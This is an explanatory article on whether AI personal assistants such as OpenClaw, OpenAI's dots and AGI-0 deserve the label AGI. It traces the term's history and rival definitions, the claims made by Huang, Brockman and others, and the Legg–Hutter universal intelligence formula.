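# Should a general-purpose AI personal assistant be called AGI?

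## Personal assistants and the term AGI

An AI personal assistant is a system that handles or advises on one person's affairs across many areas, such as scheduling, money and health. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose ability is general rather than specific to one task. For as long as the term has existed, people have disagreed about how general and how capable such AI must be. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, reports in his history of the term, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), that no definition is universally accepted. In the mid-2020s, assistants grew broad enough that some companies and commentators began to call them AGI, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to promise everyone a "personal AGI".

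### From voice commands to agents

Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa in 2014. The original versions turned speech into text and matched it to a list of requests that programmers had provided for, such as setting a timer or playing a song. They then picked out the details, such as the timer's length or the song's title, and ran the code for that request. Amazon let outside companies add to the list and called the additions "skills". If a request matched nothing, the assistant apologized or searched the web. Each assistant was a bundle of narrow AI programs, meaning programs built for one task or a small set of tasks, that shared a voice interface.

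Chatbots no longer needed a fixed list of tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues and then trained further to follow instructions. It can answer questions about tax, rashes or sonnets, though nobody wrote code for any of those subjects. At first, it could only reply with text. It could write a good letter of complaint about a wrong phone bill, for example, but the user had to send it.

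An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software, over several steps, to reach a goal that someone has set. OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025. It operated a web browser in the cloud, filling in forms and placing orders, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, released that July, could also connect to a user's Gmail, and the user could log in to other sites for it through a special browser window. The sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included preparing a briefing on the client meetings in the user's calendar, and planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

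Two later products show how far this kind of assistant has come. The first began as a solo project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer. He released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, renamed it Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw in January 2026, according to AgentWiki's *OpenClaw*. By March, more than 335,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw is open-source and runs on its owner's personal machine or a rented server. According to the project's own description, it connects the chat apps a person already uses (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal, iMessage and others) to an always-on program, the Gateway, which can use tools and run repeatable routines. Owners use it to check inboxes, coordinate calendars, run coding agents and automate recurring chores. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a background process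 that passes each incoming message to a language model with the power to act, though most people install it expecting a smarter chatbot.

OpenAI launched the second, which it calls dots, on September 29, 2026. Each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to watch it work. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, to the owner's laptop. The owner can message or call it in ChatGPT, or talk to it through Slack and Teams. The owner gives the dot a goal, and it works toward that goal without direction at every step, adapting to the owner's preferences from feedback. When it has no task, it searches the owner's apps for ways to help, and during that time it can read but cannot send or change anything.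 One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, drew up the invoice, and held it until he approved.

At launch, OpenAI offered dots only to subscribers on some of its more expensive plans. On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples. A dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, watches several websites for an apartment within budget, or rearranges the shifts at a volunteer event after finding a clash. Meta had released a personal agent, Muse, three weeks before dots, and it also runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud.

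### Model, harness, tools and memory

An assistant of this kind has four parts, and the dispute over the label is hard to follow without knowing which part does what.

The model is the language model itself. On its own, it only takes in text (and often images or sound) and produces text. It cannot open a web page, and it keeps no record of a conversation after the conversation ends.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It controls when the model runs and what input it gets, and it acts on the model's output. Tools are the actions the harness makes available, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or sending an email. Memory is usually a store of notes outside the model. The harness saves facts there and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

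One of OpenAI's examples for dots shows how the parts could work together. A television is now $300 cheaper than when its owner bought it a few weeks ago, and the assistant asks the shop to refund the difference. OpenAI has not laid out the steps in this form, but a typical agent would take roughly the following ones.

1. A timer in the harness starts a run. The harness assembles a text for the model: standing instructions, a description of each tool, and notes from memory, among them the television's model number, price and date of purchase.
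2. The model's output is a request, in a fixed format, to look up that model number on the shop's website. The harness carries out the search and adds the result to the text.
3. The model runs again on the longer text. Its output now is a request for the shop's price-match policy, which the harness fetches in turn.
4. With the policy in the text, the model drafts a refund claim and a message to the owner. The harness shows the message and holds the claim.
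5. The owner agrees, the harness submits the claim, and a new note goes into memory so that the next run does not start the same claim again.

The only personal parts of this assistant are its owner's notes and accounts, which are outside the model. The same model, with the same internal settings, can serve millions of other people at once. The separation is easy to see in OpenClaw, which an owner can run on any of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as Kahn mentions.

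The term AGI could refer to the bare model or the assembled system, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one. Some hold that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right scaffolding (another word for the harness). In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd replies that some of the remaining gaps appear to be in the model's own skills. Even if they were not, he argues, building the scaffolding is a large part of the problem, and there is no AGI until someone has built it.

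### Where the word came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for a conference on nanotechnology. He feared that a country whose factories and forces could run without people would be able to rearm very quickly, and that its rivals would feel pressed to strike first. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or have any competence beyond what the job required, as long as they could "replace human brains in tasks" from running a mine to planning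 a battle. Kahn quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem to cover more than those two kinds of work.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term was coined again around 2002. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. They had been using "Real AI". In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that he thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

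The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. Its opposite is "weak AI", an odd and rather insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Another attraction of "general intelligence" was that it recalled the "g factor", the common element that psychologists infer from people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests. Goertzel had doubts about the new name too, because no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

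The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), announced that it was naming a field that had not had a name. By its definition, as Kahn quotes it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. This differs a good deal from Gubrud's definition, because it makes learning a condition and leaves out replacing workers.

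The term "AGI" also favored one side of a disagreement among researchers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of researchers training computers to master single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered it "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She points out that many of the narrow projects later contributed to the broader ones.

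Companies then spread the term beyond this small circle. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of its first business plan. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it wrote of "human-level AI", in a passage that AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes. In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter committing itself to AGI that benefits all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and most later arguments go back to this definition. The term soon acquired legal force as well. Under the deal that came with Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered models only up to AGI, so a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI.

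Meanwhile, the range of tasks people had in mind was shrinking. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". A later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell in Scientific American, the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That is also the setting in which a personal assistant works.

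### How broad, how good, how independent

Much of the disagreement since then comes from running three questions together.

Breadth is the number of different kinds of task a system can do. Performance level is how well it does them compared with people, and anyone defining AGI has to specify which people: the average adult, a skilled professional, or the best in the world. Todd puts the two on a grid. Deep Blue was narrow and strong, while GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was perhaps general and weak. Both scales are continuous, and Todd concedes that any cutoff for when a system is general enough to be called AGI is ultimately arbitrary, though he thinks the human level is the natural place to draw the line.

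Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. It varies separately from the other two. A robot vacuum cleaner can run for weeks unsupervised but does only one task, while the first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but only responded to prompts. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, using the words "highly autonomous". In a 2025 interview that Kahn cites, Legg required only that an AGI be able to do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". He set no standard for how independently it must work and did not mention jobs.

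A personal assistant is hard to classify because it does well on breadth but wasn't designed for what several of the definitions measure. One dot may deal with an internet bill, a flat hunt and a volunteer rota in the same week, which no narrow system could do. But it does these things to serve its owner's goals. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could take a person's place in a factory or an army, and the charter's test is whether it outperforms people at paid work. Few households ever employed anyone to watch their internet bill, so an assistant could do that job perfectly without displacing anyone.

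OpenAI describes dots partly as helpers and partly as workers. In a speech reported in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, chief executive Sam Altman introduced them as an "AI helper that always has your back" and compared delegating to one with delegating to a "high agency engineer or a chief of staff", both of which are salaried jobs. The company also previewed specialist agents for employers, each with its own identity and credentials and a single defined job, such as procurement or processing invoices. These come closer to replacing a worker than the personal version does, but they are much narrower. Todd argues that the human level matters because AI below it remains a tool that makes people more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently and add to the supply of labour. A personal assistant has the role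 of a tool but much of the breadth Todd associates with AI that adds to the labour supply, so whether it counts as AGI depends heavily on whether a definition puts role or breadth first.

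## Who has called a personal assistant AGI

Few people have said outright that a personal assistant is AGI. More often, someone says something similar and a headline turns it into that. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- An assistant that people can use today is itself AGI.
- An assistant runs on a model that is AGI.
- AGI does not exist yet, but once somebody builds it, people will get it in the form of an assistant.

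Any of these can be true without the others. A model might be capable enough to count as AGI while the assistant built on it is not, because the harness gives the model few tools or makes it ask permission at every step. Conversely, an assistant that keeps notes might meet Goertzel and Pennachin's condition that an AGI must be able to learn, even if its bare model could not. And a company can sincerely promise everyone an AGI assistant when no product on the market is close to being one.

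Nearly everyone who makes these claims sells assistants, models or chips. They may still be right, but this is a good reason to check how each of them defined AGI, if they did.

### Early promises from Altman and Zuckerberg

On February 9, 2025, Altman published an essay about how OpenAI would make sure that "everyone on Earth" could use AGI for their own goals and creative work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), one of his ideas, which he admitted was "strange-sounding", was to give each person a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power to spend on AI.

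Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a more personal version of the promise in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30 of that year. He predicted that everyone would have a superintelligence that knew them "deeply" and helped them reach their goals, have adventures and "be a better friend to those you care about". He also expected devices such as glasses, which can pick up what the wearer sees and hears, to become people's main computers.

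Zuckerberg does not mention AGI in the letter. He writes about "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability and which, as Kahn points out, most researchers treat as a separate milestone from AGI. He doesn't define it or offer a test for it, and he says only that it is "now in sight", not that Meta has built it. The letter is still relevant to the dispute over AGI because he explains what he thinks such a system is for. He contrasts Meta with unnamed others in the industry who he says want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity to live on handouts. His description is hostile, but the goal he attacks resembles the one in OpenAI's charter, which measures AGI by economically valuable work. Zuckerberg would measure success by how well people do at whatever they choose to pursue.

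His vision also suits his business. Meta sells smart glasses and runs social networks, and he expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". TechSpot reported that the letter came out just before Meta's quarterly results and gave few details about products.

### A phone assistant named AGI

Small start-ups make the boldest claim, that the assistant itself is AGI. The clearest case is AGI, Inc., which uses the term in its own name and its product's name.

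Div Garg, the founder of AGI, Inc., left a PhD at Stanford to start MultiOn, raised more than $30 million for it, and later spun AGI, Inc. out of it. In Entrepreneur's *I turned down a near million dollar job offer from OpenAI*, he describes the new company's aim as "bringing a personal assistant to every phone and every device". In January 2026 the company showed its assistant, AGI-0, at the technology fair CES. Homecrux described an app that takes spoken requests, such as ordering food or booking a cab, and carries them out by operating the phone's other apps much as the owner would. Peru (2026), in *AGI Is Showing What Hands-Free AI Can Actually Do on a Phone*, singled out AGI-0 for going beyond the simple tasks of older voice assistants.

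AGI Inc uses "AGI" as the name of its product. Its product page, *AGI In Action*, begins, "AGI is your personalized, proactive co-worker for every device," and later adds that "AGI works across every domain" and "learns from you". Breadth and learning are two of the things people most often require of AGI, but these sentences can be true of the product even if it isn't AGI in the technical sense. The company offers no definition that would let anyone check that larger claim.

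The company does offer test results, which measure how well AGI-0 operates screens. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in 20 real phone apps, the company reports a score of 97.4%, against about 74% for the runner-up. On OSWorld, which uses desktop computers, it reports 62.9%, the best score on its chart, though the agent failed more than a third of the tasks. Customers can try about 40 tasks for free or pay $149 a month for about 400, or about 37 cents a task.

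Garg's undated essay *Everyday AGI* is more cautious than the product page, where "AGI" is already for sale. He writes about what his company must do "to get there", so everyday AGI is still a goal in the essay. He wants an AI that can "schedule your meetings, plan your trips", summarize research and take over dull routines, but he doesn't define AGI here either. He stresses that an everyday AGI has to be as dependable as a smartphone, and that an agent that works 90% of the time on easy demonstrations isn't good enough.

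Garg's customers include phone owners, and in *AGI Inc announces collaboration with Qualcomm* he also offers the company's agent software to firms that make devices with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. A second start-up, Teamily AI, announced $20 million of funding and said in the same text that its assistant and social app is "redefining Personal AGI".

### Huang and the billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a much more famous claim in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away AGI was. Fridman supplied the definition himself, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He began with an AI that could "essentially do your job", then said it would have to start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. This would involve finding customers, selling to them and managing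 a team of people and agents. He brought up OpenClaw as the sort of system he had in mind, and asked whether such an AI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years off.

"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang then made the test much easier to pass, saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He suggested that an agent like OpenClaw might create a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars, but that would be the app's revenue, not the company's value. And a fad that dies in a few months is hardly a company that someone has grown and run. Huang gave no actual example, saying only that such a success was "not out of the question".

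A minute or so later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The first version of Fridman's test was whether an AI could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. By that test, Huang's answer meant that AGI had not arrived.

Kahn calls the billion-dollar test very unusual. It is more specific than most definitions of AGI. It is also narrower, because those definitions tend to require a vast range of human cognitive skills, and a person can build a successful business without all of them.

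The test is also a poor fit for a personal assistant. OpenClaw, the product under discussion, is a personal assistant, but Huang talked about agents making money and did not cite the help OpenClaw gives its owners. He said people in China were already sending their agents out to find work, and he wouldn't be surprised if one created a hit digital influencer or an app for feeding a virtual pet. An agent could pass Fridman's test with one lucky app despite being hopeless at managing a calendar, or fail it by never founding a company despite running a family's finances and appointments faultlessly for years. Huang's statement therefore gives almost no support to the idea that a personal assistant is AGI.

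### OpenAI's "personal AGI"

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* on its website. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026), the latter OpenAI's chief scientist, say the company aims to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Press reports such as NDTV's *OpenAI outlines vision to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone equally* call the same plan "Built to benefit everyone".

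With that goal, OpenAI was promising to deliver AGI to people as something personal, not announcing that ChatGPT or a successor had already qualified. The rest of the plan puts AGI in the future. Altman and Pachocki describe OpenAI's first phase as "research toward AGI" and its second as "continued progress toward AGI", and they hope AI researchers will help with the "transition to the post-AGI world". NDTV also took the plan to be about what should happen once such systems exist. OpenAI's *Our principles* contains a similar promise, to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible.

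The plan does not define a personal AGI, and the company's older definition of AGI does not fit the phrase very well. OpenAI's *Charter* requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Altman and Pachocki, by contrast, write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals. Their examples of what AI can do for someone include sorting out a medical bill, caring for an aging parent and starting a small business. A system could do these things with a high degree of autonomy while its owner chooses the goals, so the two texts don't strictly contradict each other. But the plan doesn't make clear how capable an assistant must be for OpenAI to consider the promise kept.

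*AGI For One, Please* (Solon, 2026) defines personal AGI as a system built around one individual that understands their circumstances, learns from experience, and helps find and solve the problems they care about. Cien Solon, who runs a company that helps organisations design AI systems, used to assume that "general" meant useful to almost anyone for almost anything, but now doubts it. She argues that people have general intelligence, yet there is no generic human mind, since a doctor and a musician end up knowing and judging very different things. On her account, most of what matters is outside the model, in the memory, goals and skills that build up around one person over years, so two people with identical models could end up with different intelligences. She too is describing something people can start to build toward, which she calls "a future Personal AGI".

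### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI came closest to saying that AGI had arrived. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Brockman was less definite earlier in the briefing. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes a stronger remark, "I think we're there", but he made it just after leaving readers to decide for themselves. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he expected AI to cross most people's threshold for AGI around that time, perhaps with the previous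 model, Astra or the next one. He had once imagined a single moment that everybody would recognize, but now he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". The technology writer Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman described it at the briefing as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not formally calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" but thought it was "close, at least", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

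Brockman's case depended heavily on computer use, the ability to operate a computer as a person does. Until recently, most agents relied on connectors, software that someone had to write for each outside service. A connector usually covers only some of what a service can do, and many programs offer no way to attach one. A model with computer use can instead work from the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any program that a person can. Brockman calls this "almost this universal connector". He told Stratechery that OpenAI had the idea in 2015 that an AI able to work from the pixels on a screen should be able to take on any task people want help with.

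This argument from breadth is reasonable, but Astra was not the first AI system that could use a computer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, points out that Anthropic had offered a test version of computer use in 2024, and that OpenAI's own Operator could fill in web forms in January 2025. Brockman's point was that Astra used computers well enough to matter, "often at superhuman speed". If that is what began the AGI era, the threshold is a level of performance, which he did not specify.

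Press reports also differed on how OpenAI defines AGI. The Next Web gave the company's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once required AI to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, though the charter's word is "most". Anyone applying the charter would want results on paid work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI had left one of its own benchmarks for such work out of the launch.

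Brockman was talking about a model, but he also had assistants in mind. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra searched for food and booked a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI" for people's personal and working lives. It could book their tickets and haircuts, give them good advice and help with their health. He said about 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. A week after the launch, however, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* presented the same model to companies as "built for all the work businesses need to get done". Later that month OpenAI used Astra to run dots. If Brockman is right that Astra is AGI, a dot is an assistant that runs on AGI, but whether the dot is itself AGI depends on what its harness, tools and memory let it do.

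On September 6, three days after the launch, Huang dropped his earlier hedges and wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," congratulating OpenAI. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, had built OpenAI's data center there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes what Huang had at stake. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang also used his post on X to advertise the 400,000 chips that would come online next.

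Huang did not define AGI this time. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he did not mention the test he had accepted in March, which was building a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, thought Astra could build one in theory, but called this "a hypothetical" until somebody shows such a business. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

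Shortly before, on an earnings call in late August, Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* (2026). But AI that is good only at certain tasks is narrow AI.

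## The case for the label: breadth is what "general" means

Some of the best arguments that AGI already exists have nothing to do with a product launch. A novelist, four university researchers, two veteran computer scientists and a forum writer all reached that conclusion by much the same route:

1. Researchers chose the word "general" to mark a contrast with narrow AI.
2. A single model now handles tasks that nobody built it for.
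3. No person is good at everything, yet people count as generally intelligent.
4. Anyone who demands that AI be perfect, or able to do everything, has therefore changed what the word means.

If all four hold, today's leading models are AGI, and an assistant that runs on one has at least some claim to the name.

### A word with an opposite

The term's history supports the first step. In an overview of the field, Wang and Goertzel write that AGI researchers use "intelligence" to mean a "general-purpose capability" that isn't limited to a few kinds of problem. They add that this capability includes generalizing to fundamentally new areas, and critics of the breadth argument rely on this point.

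In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Sloan (2026) sets aside definitions that depend on words like "valuable", "work" and "human", because people argue about those words too. He prefers to read the term plainly. AlphaGo played the board game Go and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, both brilliantly, but neither did anything else. Language models were also trained for a single purpose, but they turned out to be useful for a vast number of other things, which surprised even the people who made them.

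Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published their paper on the language model GPT-3. He says it outdid specially trained models on a wide range of language tasks, which is generous, since GPT-3 beat those models on some tasks and trailed them on others. But his main argument is a thought experiment in which a visitor shows the researchers of 2020 a laptop connected to the models of 2026. Sloan has no doubt that they would have called it AGI, and he asks why they don't say so now.

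In *AGI is Here*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late February 2026, a writer whom commenters call Gordon similarly asks what he would have expected in 2018 that AGI could do. He answers that it would think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can do. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 clearly do the first three. He considers the fourth debatable because they can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blames the harness and the state of robotics for that more than the models. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI only just general enough for the label.

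Gordon reconstructed this standard eight years later, so it is weak evidence of what people meant at the time, and he says he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same contrast, arguing that if narrow AI can do some things as well as a human but not others, then AGI can't have any exceptions. On that reading, though, a model that can discuss law, cookery and chemistry but fails at one ordinary computer task is as narrow as Deep Blue. Todd, who doesn't think AGI has arrived, concedes that calling Claude Opus 4.6 AGI at least highlights how much more general it is than earlier systems.

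### Tasks nobody planned for

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, published the best-known early statement of the second step in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argues that the number of tasks alone doesn't separate narrow from general AI. MYCIN, a narrow system built at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. Engineers could have trained a later system on a hundred tasks, and it would still have been narrow because it could only do what they had in mind when they built it.

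A language model can go beyond that through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt. The user describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model responds without any change to its internal settings. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this with "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A prompt can define the word and ask for some, and "give" and "take" would be a correct answer. No engineer has to collect a set of equiantonyms first. Users can therefore ask for any task they can describe, though the model won't do all of them well.

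They count this "instructability" as one of five kinds of breadth, along with topics, tasks, languages, and modalities (forms of input and output such as text, images and sound). They admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was still general-purpose because engineers could program it to do many different jobs.

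### Allowing AI the gaps that people have

The third step is the center of the case that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made in Nature in February 2026. Between them they work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, humanlike methods or superhuman abilities. "No individual human can do that," Chen says of the idea that AGI must know everything and solve every problem.

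They then compare models against three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, judges chat by text and guess whether they are talking to a person. Another group at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

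According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, some proponents of the label concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but they think clear cases are still recognizable. A human has general intelligence, while a pocket calculator doesn't, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

One weakness of the argument is its use of the human comparison. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out in the comments at Daily Nous that it starts from a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans. If human tasks set the standard, there needs to be a reason to leave out the ones that require hands. This objection matters less for a personal assistant, which works mostly on a computer.

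A more serious problem is that people can often learn to do what they can't yet do. Sloan accepts this, crediting models with "immediate generality" and a diligent human with "eventual generality". He also agrees that people can solve some unfamiliar puzzles in minutes while a model struggles. He still thinks the label fits, and offers a rule he calls Robin's Razor: "if you find yourself parsing different flavors of generality, it's AGI." But distinguishing kinds of generality may be how someone finds out that a system has one kind and lacks another.

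Nobody in this camp relies on breadth alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write of models performing "competently", and Chen and his co-authors ask for depth. Gordon's "meaningfully attempt" is the loosest standard, and GPT-2 could attempt many tasks, though it did them badly. The argument therefore needs a minimum level of performance, but its supporters don't agree on one.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

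The comparison with ENIAC suggests that a machine is either general or not. That is nearly true of computers, because Alan Turing defined a universal machine mathematically. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence, and named a 2007 paper as the best attempt he knew of to do so.

One of its two authors was Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier. After reviewing dozens of expert definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on a single sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

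Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action, including a program or a person pressing keys.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The goal is whatever earns reward.
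- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that respect the cap on reward.
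- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong.

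Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. The first has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second about one in a million. An agent that collects half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 512 times as high as an agent that collects all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one.

This is why Deep Blue does badly on the formula. It gets a high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can't do anything in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward before, because such a program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The formula therefore favors breadth over excellence at one task, as the first step of the argument would suggest. But it combines breadth and performance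 in a single number, so a system can also raise its score by getting better at what it already does. Goertzel later proposed a formal measure of how general a system's intelligence is, separate from how intelligent it is.

Nobody can compute Υ for a real assistant, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K, the length of an environment's shortest description, in general. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating Υ by running an agent through a large sample of simulated environments and using a computable measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time.

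Even that would be hard to apply to an assistant. Its environment is somebody's life, including an inbox, a bank, a landlord and a doctor, and there is no single agreed reward. The weights are also a problem, because a household's affairs would take a very long program to describe and so would count for almost nothing compared with toy games. Learning to alternate between two buttons could add more to an assistant's score than handling its owner's taxes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also admit that the ranking of agents can change with the kind of computer used to measure program length.

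The formula doesn't set a threshold for AGI, either. Leaving aside agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the best expected future reward and that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter don't mark any point between the two as "general", and they don't know where a human would fall. They even wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. The formula supports the idea that one system can be more general than another, but anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived has to choose the cutoff themselves.

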